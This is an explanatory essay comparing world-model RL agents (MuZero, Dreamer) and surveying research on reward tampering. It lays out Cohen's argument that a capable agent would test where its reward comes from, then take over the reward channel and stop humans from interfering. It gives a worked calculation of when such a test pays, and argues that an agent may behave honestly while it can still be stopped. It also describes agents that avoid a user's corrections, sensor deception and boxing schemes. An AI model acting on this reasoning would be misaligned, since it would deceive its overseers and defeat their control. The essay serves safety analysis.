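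The individual scores also give some idea of which quirks MuZero's data could have contained. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, far below the million points at which that game's score rolls over. In Qbert it averaged 72,276. If the blinking-platform trick was worth nearly a million points in MuZero's games too, MuZero can have used it in at most about 7% of its test games. A model trained on this play had little or no chance to learn either fault, even though both would have affected reward enormously.

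### How Dreamer learns its model

The third version of Dreamer, DreamerV3, learns a recurrent latent model, which updates a running memory at every step. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe six parts:

| Part | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sequence model | The memory hₜ, from the previous memory, latent variables and action |
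| Encoder | The latent variables zₜ, from the memory and the current observation xₜ |
| Dynamics predictor | A guess at zₜ from the memory alone, without the observation |
| Reward predictor | The reward rₜ |
| Continuation predictor | Whether the episode goes on, cₜ |
| Decoder | A reconstruction of the observation xₜ |

The latent state combines hₜ and zₜ. During training on recorded play, the encoder uses each observation to compute zₜ, and the dynamics predictor learns to predict zₜ without the observation. An imagined rollout has no observations, so the dynamics predictor supplies zₜ instead of the encoder.

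The loss for each step is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep. The first term is

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ),

which is small when the latent state makes the actual observation, reward and continuation probable. L_dyn and L_rep both measure how far the dynamics predictor's guess is from the encoder's output. L_dyn improves the guess, while L_rep makes the encoder's output easier to guess. Neither has any effect once the gap is below a small threshold, which prevents the model from making its latent states predictable by emptying them of information.

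Two more networks learn what to do. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of each latent state. Starting from states in the recorded data, the actor and the model together produce imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps. The return at each step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁],

where v is the critic's estimate and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout. If the model predicts that the episode has ended, c is 0 and nothing later counts. Training makes an action more probable if its return was higher than the critic expected, and less probable if it was lower.

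When DreamerV3 plays, its actor picks an action without looking ahead. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes background planning, which uses a model to improve a policy, from decision-time planning, which uses it to select the next action. Dreamer does only background planning, while MuZero does both. A fault in Dreamer's model can therefore affect its behavior only through what the actor learns during training.

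### Which quirks each kind of training would keep

MuZero's loss favors keeping information that helps to predict reward, value or the search's choices. DreamerV3's loss also favors keeping whatever helps to reconstruct the observation, including things that have nothing to do with the score. For an implementation quirk that occurs in the training data, this has the following consequences:

| Effect of the quirk | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
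|---|---|---|
| Changes the screen and the score | Pressure to keep it | Pressure to keep it, from both reconstruction and reward |
| Changes only the screen | No direct pressure | Pressure to keep it, from reconstruction |
| Changes only the score | Pressure to keep it, if earlier observations and actions predict it | The same |
| Changes neither, now or later | None | None |

The Qbert trick belongs in the top row because the platforms blink and the score rises. If a game's characters flickered whenever too many appeared at once, with no effect on play, the flicker would belong in the second row. The processor's temperature belongs in the last row, unless it eventually slows the game or causes a crash. If a crash ended the episode, Dreamer's training would further favor tracking the causes of the crash, because the continuation predictor has to predict when the episode ends.

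These pressures have limits. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a version of Dreamer without reconstruction, describes reconstruction as forcing all information about the observations through the model's hidden state. In practice, a detail of a few pixels contributes little to the loss, and L_rep discourages the model from keeping details that are hard to predict, such as a random flicker. The pressure from rewards weakens with delay, since MuZero on Atari and DreamerV3 both use a discount factor of 0.997, which makes a reward 1,000 steps away count for only about 5% of an immediate one. Even without pressure to keep the flicker, MuZero's latent state may carry traces of it, because training does not necessarily remove details that do no harm to its predictions.

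Keeping a quirk that changes only the screen in its model doesn't make Dreamer act on it, because the returns in its rollouts come from predicted rewards. The quirk could matter later, though, if someone used the same model to train a new policy with a different reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Dreamer's model as a task-agnostic representation that the actor and critic adapt to a particular task. A MuZero model is much less suited to such reuse, since it may have dropped whatever didn't affect the original score.

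Two experiments tested how much the training signal affects performance. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the DreamerV3 work, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) stopped either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction error from shaping the latent states. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to MuZero, which made the model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change MuZero's behavior. Reconstruction therefore seems to be essential to Dreamer and close to optional for MuZero. Neither experiment tested for quirks, and the two versions of MuZero could have behaved similarly on ordinary tasks while retaining different details.

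MuZero and DreamerV3 learn from their own play. If a plan looks good only because of an error in the model, the program is likely to try it, record the disappointing result and correct the model. If the plan relies on a real quirk of the environment, the result confirms the prediction and the program has reason to repeat the plan. A program that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't test its plans this way.

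### From DreamerV3 to late 2026

DreamerV3 appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in April 2025. It outperformed specialized programs across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. On Atari it beat MuZero at 200 million frames, with a fraction of the computing power. Its best-known result was in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world. Finding a diamond requires a long series of actions, and DreamerV3 was the first program to learn this from scratch, without recordings of human players or a curriculum of easier tasks. Every copy that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. The program needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, Hafner told Scientific American (2025), compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human.

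Dreamer 4 followed in September 2025. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, including their mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game itself during training. One network first learned to compress video frames by reconstructing images with parts missing. A second network then learned to predict the compressed frames that follow from the players' actions. After that, the researchers added a reward predictor, which learned 20 tasks from the events logged in the recordings, and a policy, which practiced inside the model.

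In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first program to find diamonds after learning only from recordings. A person also tried 16 tasks inside its world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and could complete 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best rival model. But the model has access to only the last 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes changes items in the player's inventory for no reason.

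Parts of Dreamer 4's design are meant to keep the model from predicting success that the policy's actions wouldn't bring about. The part of the network that predicts the next frame has no access to the current task, so the task can affect its predictions only through actions. Hafner et al. selected half of the training sequences for showing a player completing a task. They left this half out when training the model's predictions, since it would have made success look too common. These measures reduce model errors that a policy could exploit, but they don't filter out bugs in Minecraft itself that the players used.

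The model also needs few recordings of actions. When Hafner et al. gave it all of the video but only 100 hours of actions, it reached 85% or 100% of the score it got with every action, depending on the measure of image quality. They suggest that future models could learn general knowledge from web videos, which have no record of actions. A model trained that way would not be limited to one game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that now also covers Dreamer 4, compares the approach to large language models, which also learn from large, varied datasets before they are trained on particular tasks. It notes that Dreamer 4's model is more powerful than those of earlier Dreamers but slower to run.

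Several projects in 2026 changed the training signal or the structure of the earlier Dreamers. *Dreamer-CDP* predicts the network's own internal representations instead of reconstructing images, so a model called "Dreamer" is no longer necessarily trained directly to preserve what is on the screen. ResDreamer, from *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model*, stacks several levels of latent states and keeps a reconstruction loss. In November, *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* applied further learning at test time to DreamerV3 and two relatives, TWISTER and R2I, which use different kinds of network for memory. A model that keeps learning while in use could pick up quirks of the machine it runs on as well as those in its original data.

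The main versions compare with AlphaZero as follows:

| | AlphaZero | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of transitions in planning | Hand-written rules engine | Learned dynamics function | Learned recurrent latent model | Learned video model |
| Source of reward in planning | Engine's score for finished games, network's estimate otherwise | Learned reward and value, with the game's score as the target | Learned reward predictor and critic, with the game's reward as the target | Learned reward predictor and critic, with logged events as the target |
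| Content of the state | Board position and recent history, in labeled planes | Unlabeled numbers that predict reward, value and policy | Unlabeled numbers that reconstruct the observation and predict reward and continuation | Compressed video frames and past actions |
| Training data | Self-play inside the engine | Its own play in the actual game software | Its own play in the actual game software | 2,541 hours of human play |

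## The case that a learned model can bring the machine into the plan

MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict the results of their actions and the reward they will receive. The reward is a number that software records. In most games this number matches what the designers wanted, so a model that predicts one also predicts the other. Cohen and colleagues considered what a far more capable learner would do once it could tell that the number might not match what the designers wanted. They concluded that it would have reason to find out which of the two its reward depends on, and then to take control of how the number is recorded.

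### Two explanations of the same reward

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Cohen explained it with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the camera's image, and the program receives that number as its reward. The program must learn from experience which actions raise the number. Because the box is always right, a badly chosen goal can't cause what follows.

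Two models of the world fit everything the program has observed. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box, which is far from the program. In the proximal model, reward equals the number in the camera's image, which is closer to the program. Other proximal models could equate reward with the signal in a wire or the value in a memory cell. All these models make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the program.

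But the two models lead to different plans. If the distal model is true, the program can get more reward only by improving the world, whereas if the proximal model is true, it can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Holding up the paper also tests the models, because if the box shows 0.6 and the program receives 1, the distal model is wrong. A further test might show that reward depends on the memory cell and not the camera, but that would only move the source of reward closer to the program. Cohen and colleagues' general point is that the program cannot distinguish a message from what it refers to. It may conclude that the act of sending the reward satisfied people, and no observation can refute this.

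People could try to teach the difference by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button to mark the resulting reward as invalid. Cohen replied that these data would also fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button.

Once a test has ruled out the distal model, the program's best long-term plan is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. It would have to stop people from interfering, because if it only overwrote the memory cell for a day, they would notice and switch it off. Further precautions would always make its reward slightly more secure. Cohen gave the example of a defense against comets, which might raise the chance of maximal reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Such precautions use energy, some of which people would want for growing food. Cohen and Hutter wrote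 in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced program of this kind would likely be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

Omohundro's chess robot protected its computer in order to play more chess, whereas this program would do so because its reward comes from there.

### The six assumptions

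The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen went through in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced program forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no large inductive bias against the proximal model. An inductive bias is a tendency to favor some explanations over others before seeing any data.
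4. A test that distinguishes the two models is available and cheap.
5. If the program has a rich enough choice of actions, some way of taking control of its reward probably exists, unless a theoretical argument rules it out.
6. A sufficiently advanced program can probably beat less capable opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions lead to the test, and the last two lead to the takeover. Cohen presented all of them as likely, not certain. He has also designed a theoretical program that doesn't meet the second assumption.

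Accidental tampering requires none of them. The policy that exploited the fault in Qbert contained no hypothesis about where its points came from, and evolution kept it because its score was high. Cohen and colleagues' argument is about deliberate tampering by programs more capable than people.

### Which assumption a rules engine removes

A planner with a complete rules engine does not meet the first assumption, because its environment is known. AlphaZero's engine supplies every transition and every final score, so the planner only has to form hypotheses about how to play well. For this reason, Cohen told Hear This Idea that "optimal control" might be a better name than reinforcement learning for what AlphaZero does. Cohen called a known environment a luxury, available for chess but not for work in the real world or for most economically useful tasks.

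The engine has to supply the score as well as the moves. Suppose a planner uses hand-written code for the moves but learns to predict the result from past readings of the score register. If the faulty sequence of moves from the earlier example often led to a recorded win, the planner could learn to predict a win from that sequence. It would then have a proximal model of reward, even though programmers wrote all its transitions.

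A program that learns chess from experience, such as MuZero, does have an unknown environment, but Cohen expects the argument to fail for it at the third assumption. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is very simple. The rival hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a reward that depends on how this computer evaluates the game. A rational program would assume the simpler hypothesis without testing it. Cohen also found it hard to see what the test would be, since the program's only actions are chess moves.

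The same reasoning protects a program much less if its work involves computers. A program that manages a data center already needs to represent processors, memory and the people who maintain them. Adding the hypothesis that its own reward is a value in one of those memories makes its model only slightly more complicated. Cohen expects many advanced systems to build on world models already trained on broad data, so the proximal hypothesis would add little complexity even for programs with narrower jobs.

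### A test over 100 steps

Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step under either model. Tampering earns 1 per step if the proximal model is true and 0 if it is false. The program can also tamper for one step, see what reward it gets, and choose the better course for the other 99.

| Plan | Total if the proximal model is true | Total if it is false |
|---|---|---|
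| Honest work throughout | 60 | 60 |
| Tampering throughout | 100 | 0 |
| One test step, then the better course | 100 | 59.4 |

Compared with honest work, the test gains 40 if the proximal model is true and loses 0.6 if it is false. If the program gives the proximal model a probability of p, the test pays when

40p > 0.6(1 − p), or p > 0.6 ÷ 40.6,

which is about 1.5%. A program that had to commit itself for all 100 steps would tamper only if p were above 60%. The chance to test first therefore makes a large difference, because a program that thinks the proximal model very unlikely can still have good reason to check.

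For N steps instead of 100, the threshold is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4N). It is 60% for a single step, 13% for 10 steps and 0.15% for 1,000. For a task that never ends, it is about 0.45% with the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero used on Atari. Cohen therefore said that the fourth assumption can fail for a program that maximizes only its next few rewards, because a test takes up more of that short horizon.

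The calculation also shows roughly how large the bias in the third assumption must be to rule out a test. One common way to favor simple hypotheses is to halve a hypothesis's odds for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. If the proximal model needs seven more digits than the distal one, its odds are 1 to 128, and a test over 100 steps isn't worthwhile. For 1,000 steps, ten digits are enough. Adding a planet with a computer on it to the rules of chess would take vastly more than ten digits, so even an extremely long horizon would not make a chess program test the idea. The data-center program already has a description of its computer, so the difference could be fewer than seven digits.

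The result also depends heavily on the risk of getting caught. If there is a 10% chance that people notice the test and switch the program off for good, but any later tampering is safe, the threshold rises from 1.5% to about 18%. If the chance is above about 40%, the test isn't worth running even for a program that is certain of the proximal model. Cohen similarly argued that programs that can't yet overpower people would do badly to attempt anything suspicious, because people would shut them down. On this view, honest behavior from such a program is weak evidence about what it would do if it could not be stopped.

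MuZero and DreamerV3 don't make this calculation. Each learns a single model rather than assigning probabilities to several competing ones, and each tries new actions largely by chance. Either could still discover tampering by accident, or because its model predicted a high reward for it, but neither would plan actions to test where reward comes from.

### Modeling reward without wanting it

The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes that a program that knows where its reward comes from will therefore want it. In Turner's view, a training procedure uses reward to change a program, and the program need not aim at reward. Cohen's interviewer gave the example of a breeder who picks the best of ten dogs at some task and breeds from it. The dogs get better over the generations, though none learns about the selection.

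Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does and still have no reason to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting trash. A critic who replied to Cohen online gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what the monk cares about.

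Cohen answered with the example of a program that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. The program can't know in advance what counts as success in a new game, so to do well it has to treat the score as evidence about its goal, try out ideas about what raises the score, and act on the best one. Cohen thought this already amounts to maximizing reward, whatever deeper motive the program might have. Cohen also thought it implausible that a program could become much better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

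Part of this dispute is about words. Turner would describe a program as simply wanting to win at chess, while Cohen would describe the same program as convinced that reward comes from winning at chess. They would make the same predictions about it, and Cohen accepts that such a program would not tamper.

There is still disagreement about whether a program that learns from the score would choose the reward over the game. Another online critic pointed out that a player can use the score to find out how a game works and still not want points from cheating. The objection succeeds on this point, because the video game example shows only that a capable program must learn from reward.

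Turner's argument is less convincing for a planner that ranks its plans by predicted reward. If MuZero's model correctly predicted that a sequence of moves would overwrite the score with a higher one, nothing in its search formula would count against that sequence. Turner was writing mainly about programs that learn a policy without a world model, but did not expect a tree search with a neural network to seek reward for its own sake either, and suggested that the key factor is probably how much of the computation is search at the time of acting. MuZero's network steers the search towards the kinds of moves that earlier searches preferred, so the search might barely explore a plan unlike anything in past play, however much reward the model would predict for it.

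Turner also pointed to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but did not make that their main aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have lived. It has not had time, for instance, to adapt human behavior to sperm banks. A program with a learned world model can practice in situations that have never occurred, and training can correct its policy before they arise. DreamerV3 already trains its policy on imagined rollouts, though these rollouts could train it to tamper only if its model predicted that tampering would work.

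Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it unprompted. The original argument assumed that a program would have no concept of reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins.

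Turner concedes a point that may be the most important part of his position for confinement. He quotes Quintin Pope, another critic of the reward-seeking view, who says an AI system would probably want control of the button to keep anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. The trash robot would then have a reason to seize the button even though it didn't want reward. Cohen and Turner disagree about the motive, but on either account a capable planner may make plans about the source of its reward if its model includes that source.

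### MuZero and open-ended models

Whether training would ever produce such a model is a separate question. In May 2024, Leong asked in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* whether developers should avoid reinforcement learning where they can. In the replies on the online forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, and a user called porby discussed MuZero.

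porby argued that the danger depends on how much room training has to find unexpected solutions. Suppose a two-legged robot in a simulation gets no reward until it has climbed a mountain 15 kilometers away. If training succeeded at all, the robot might have learned to exploit the simulated physics and launch itself across the world. A reward for every well-placed step would leave much less room for this. In practice, though, training almost never finds such a distant reward without a great deal of built-in guidance, and porby counted powerful world models as part of that guidance. MuZero can find superhuman ways to play, but the structure of the game and the way the program models it guide the search. porby was therefore confident that MuZero's training would not wander off and produce a general superintelligence with its own plans for the world.

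Byrnes agreed about MuZero but thought the reassurance would not extend to an open-ended system that could model anything, including itself. porby replied that it would still apply in one sense, because any training that works needs guidance, and guidance limits where the training can go. Byrnes accepted that completely unguided training would fail, but argued that a system could have enough structure to learn and still be free to surprise its designers. Nobody can tell from MuZero's source code which chess strategies it will discover, and Byrnes added that nobody could have predicted from the architecture of the human brain that a civilization of humans would invent nuclear weapons. porby didn't dispute this, and agreed that methods like MuZero's are more worrying in a fully general environment.

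By then they barely disagreed about MuZero itself. A model trained only on board positions, moves and results has no record of hardware to learn from. Neither of them made the argument in terms of data, but it is consistent with both positions. Even MuZero's most surprising chess strategy is a sequence of chess moves. Byrnes's open-ended system would differ from MuZero both in what it could observe and in how freely it could learn.

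Hardware can still indirectly affect the results of games. If an operator gave extra processors to whichever player castled first, MuZero, like AlphaZero, would learn to castle too often. But its model would contain only a link between castling and winning. If the operator began giving the processors for a different move, MuZero could not predict the change and would keep castling until it learned otherwise from new games.

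Hafner and colleagues have proposed training a model on large amounts of web video, which would include footage of processors and people installing them. Such a model could represent the idea that a faster computer helps a program win. To use this idea in a plan, the program would also have to connect the computers in the videos with the one it runs on. Videos of other people's machines do not establish that connection by themselves, so the program would need evidence about its own situation, such as documents that describe it or the result of a test like the one with the paper and the camera.

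## The case that a fixed reward or a limited reach can do the confining instead

Suppose a program's model connects the computers in its training videos with the one it runs on, and correctly predicts that certain actions would overwrite the program's score. Whether the program takes those actions still depends on how it scores the predicted result and whether its actions can reach the memory that holds the score. Under the third view, there would therefore be no limit on what the model learns, and the objective would be confined by fixing how the program scores results or by limiting what its actions can reach.

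In the score register example, the planner with a learned model chose the odd sequence of moves because it took its reward from the register. Suppose the same model also predicts the final board position, and a hand-written rule computes the reward from that position instead of from the register. The odd sequence ends in a lost position, so every rollout of it scores −1, whatever the register would contain. The planner therefore plays for the draw, although its model still contains the quirk.

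### Scoring every future with the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues call the general method current-reward-function optimization. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes reward. Let Θₜ stand for the settings of the reward function installed at time t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the reward those settings give to state Sₜ. A standard agent maximizes

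Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

so it can gain either by improving the states or by changing the settings. An agent that uses the alternative method, planning at time k, maximizes

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The planner scores every predicted state with the reward settings in place when it makes the plan. It may predict that an action will change those settings later, but the change itself doesn't raise any plan's score.

Everitt et al. illustrate the difference on a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is Θ_diamond times the number of diamonds there plus Θ_rock times the number of rocks. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings are wrong and reward rocks (+1) while penalizing diamonds (−1). Two special tiles flip the settings when the agent stands on them. A user, who stands on the agent's direct route, corrects both settings if the agent passes.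 With two rocks and one diamond to move, three possible plans score as follows once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Reward per step, settings installed by then | Reward per step, original settings |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the tiles, bring both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond setting to +1, bring everything | 3 | 1 |
| Pass the user, bring only the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent chooses the second plan. An agent that scores all three plans with the original settings prefers the first, so it gains nothing from using the tiles. But the original settings were a mistake, and whether the agent lets the user correct them depends on another design choice.

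One version of the agent takes into account that new settings would change its later actions. It avoids the user, because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, and it goes on collecting them. The other version plans as if its present settings will stay the same, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects the settings as the agent passes, and from then on it collects diamonds. This second version can act inconsistently. If the correction came later, it might first fill the goal area with rocks and then have to clear them out.

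These results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores states of the world, not its own settings. The first condition fails, for example, if other people or programs can read the function, because an agent might then change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Keeping a reward function fixed doesn't correct mistakes in it, so Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. On the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. But its designers have to specify in advance how corrections relate to intentions, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn this from experience.

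### A test for instrumental goals

Everitt and colleagues reach these conclusions with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

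For the standard agent, a path runs from an action through the later settings to a later reward. The alternative method removes the arrow from the later settings to the reward. The version that avoids the user still has a longer path, which runs from the action through the later settings, the agent's next action, and the state to the reward. Planning as if the settings will never change removes this path too. If every path from an object to a reward goes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the object is to make it more informative, as when a robot wipes its camera lens.

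The test can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The operator who rewards castling with extra processors shows another limit. A path runs from castling through the processors and the later moves to the result of the game. Scoring the result with a fixed, correct rule leaves this path in place, so a program that learned about the scheme could seek processors even if its reward function never changed. Fixing the reward function removes the reason to tamper with the score, but not the reasons to seek resources that help the program score well.

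### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Scoring future outcomes with the present reward function doesn't prevent this, since that function would also give the false reading a high score.

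In Everitt et al.'s second grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which they compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to fill all four tiles with fakes and walk to the goal area. A reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations could prevent this by rewarding only one exact route, but programming the route directly would usually be easier.

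Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed scoring the world that the model infers instead of what the agent sees. The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. Its utility is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. A false observation doesn't raise this utility if the model knows that the observation is false.

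Hibbard's first example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent observes s and v, unless it chooses to replace those observations with values of its own. It earns 1 whenever its action matches r, which it never sees, and 0 otherwise. Since r always copies the previous value of s, an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. But s follows its own rule in only 99% of steps, so an agent that replaced its observations would soon be right 99% of the time, then 98%, and eventually no more often than chance. The agent therefore earns more if it keeps watching. Hibbard offered examples, not a general proof, and pointed out that the incentive to keep watching disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations.

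Other utility functions defined on states can still reward self-deception. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) found that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on an inner state that excludes the delusion. If the state also includes what the sensors display, a utility function may directly assign high utility to false displays. The paper also considers agents that are still learning which utility function is correct. These agents can cheat by shifting the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

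### MuZero and Dreamer learn their rewards

MuZero and Dreamer both score their imagined futures with learned predictors rather than a separate, fixed reward function. Those predictors would learn to predict reward from an overwritten register if the overwrite appeared in their training data.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes treats learning the reward as a defining feature of the model-based RL programs he discusses. They learn about the true reward function only by seeing its outputs, and can't use it to score a hypothetical state. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, similarly note that current-reward-function optimization is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward function's settings. AlphaZero comes closer to this condition because its engine can score any finished game in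 the search tree, though its value network estimates the value of unfinished ones.

A learned predictor may still stay with the task. Byrnes argues that a concept that already predicts a reward tends to keep the credit for it, because training makes changes only when a reward differs from the prediction. For example, someone who learned as a child that candy is rewarding may learn as an adult that certain brain signals accompany the reward, but this knowledge alone doesn't make them want the signals. By this reasoning, a predictor that first linked reward to winning would keep that link as long as its predictions were right. An accidental overwrite would weaken this protection by delivering a reward the predictor had not expected.

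Developers could also freeze the predictor after training. Later tampering would not affect it, but the frozen network would keep any quirk that had already affected its training data. It would also only approximate the reward, so a planner could look for states that the network scores too highly.

### LeCun's hard-wired cost

Yann LeCun has proposed a design that comes much closer to combining a learned model with a fixed score. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a learned world model predicts the results of possible actions. A cost module rates the predicted states, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost and carries out the first one. The design also includes a short-term memory and a configurator that prepares the other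 modules for each task.

LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divides the agent's cost module into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine or a violation of coded limits on behavior. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, much as a value network predicts future reward. The paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behavior can't drift. But it also lets the configurator modulate this cost to produce different behavior at different times, so the protection depends partly on what controls the configurator.

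Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to put in an immutable cost, without disputing that such a cost is possible. LeCun's paper suggests terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. If hunger means a low battery, and the model predicts that people might not recharge the battery, the planner has a reason to gain control of its own power supply. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it applies even if the cost function never changes. Byrnes thinks removing those terms wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be essential to learning and useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create similar reasons to seek power.

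LeCun's paper also suggests terms that would make the machine enjoy human company and dislike human pain. Since it gives no code for them, Byrnes supplies a plausible version. People label video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, a network learns to reproduce their scores, and developers freeze it inside the cost module. A planner could get excellent scores from this network by keeping people on a heroin drip, as long as they kept praising it. It might also find that films with odd textures score higher than any real event. Freezing the network prevents the planner from changing it, but also leaves in place errors that the planner can exploit. The critic adds a second source of error, because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its experience.

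Byrnes presents this as an open problem, not a proof that the design must fail. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply, suggests changes to the architecture that might address the problem. H-JEPA is the hierarchical world model in LeCun's proposal.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed current models to be brittle. In a talk he gave while still at Meta, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The goals AMI Labs lists include controllable and safe systems, understanding the real world, persistent memory and planning. None of these goals specifies a cost function, so they leave Byrnes's question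 unanswered.

LeCun's recent comments put more weight on limiting what AI systems can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that he blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to keep the agents from outside systems.

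### A learned model in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It shows how much an enclosure might achieve if it did not leak. BoMAI may learn a model of the whole world, but it does not plan far ahead and cannot act on the world around it. Michael Cohen's later argument about two models of reward concerns programs that can do both.

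BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI maximizes only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and all its remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI's text can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, which is too late to change the rewards BoMAI is maximizing.

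But the agent acts on a learned model, which may not match the diagram. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that considers whether it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with a memory cell in the agent's computer. This would be useless if reward is what the operator types (the distal model), but it might increase the agent's reward if reward is what the computer stores (the proximal model).

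The proposed solution favors models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at one half, 20 extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. A model in which reward depends on events outside the room has to simulate those events during the episode, while a model of the room can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Suppose β is small enough to give the true model a million times the combined weight of all models that need more memory. The chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of those models forever is then less than one in a million.

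While BoMAI learns, a human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes. Cohen et al. prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and needs the mentor less and less. They also prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onward BoMAI always plans with a model in which its actions can't affect its reward through the outside world.

The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious relies on several assumptions:

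- The true environment and the mentor's true behavior are among the possibilities that BoMAI considers.
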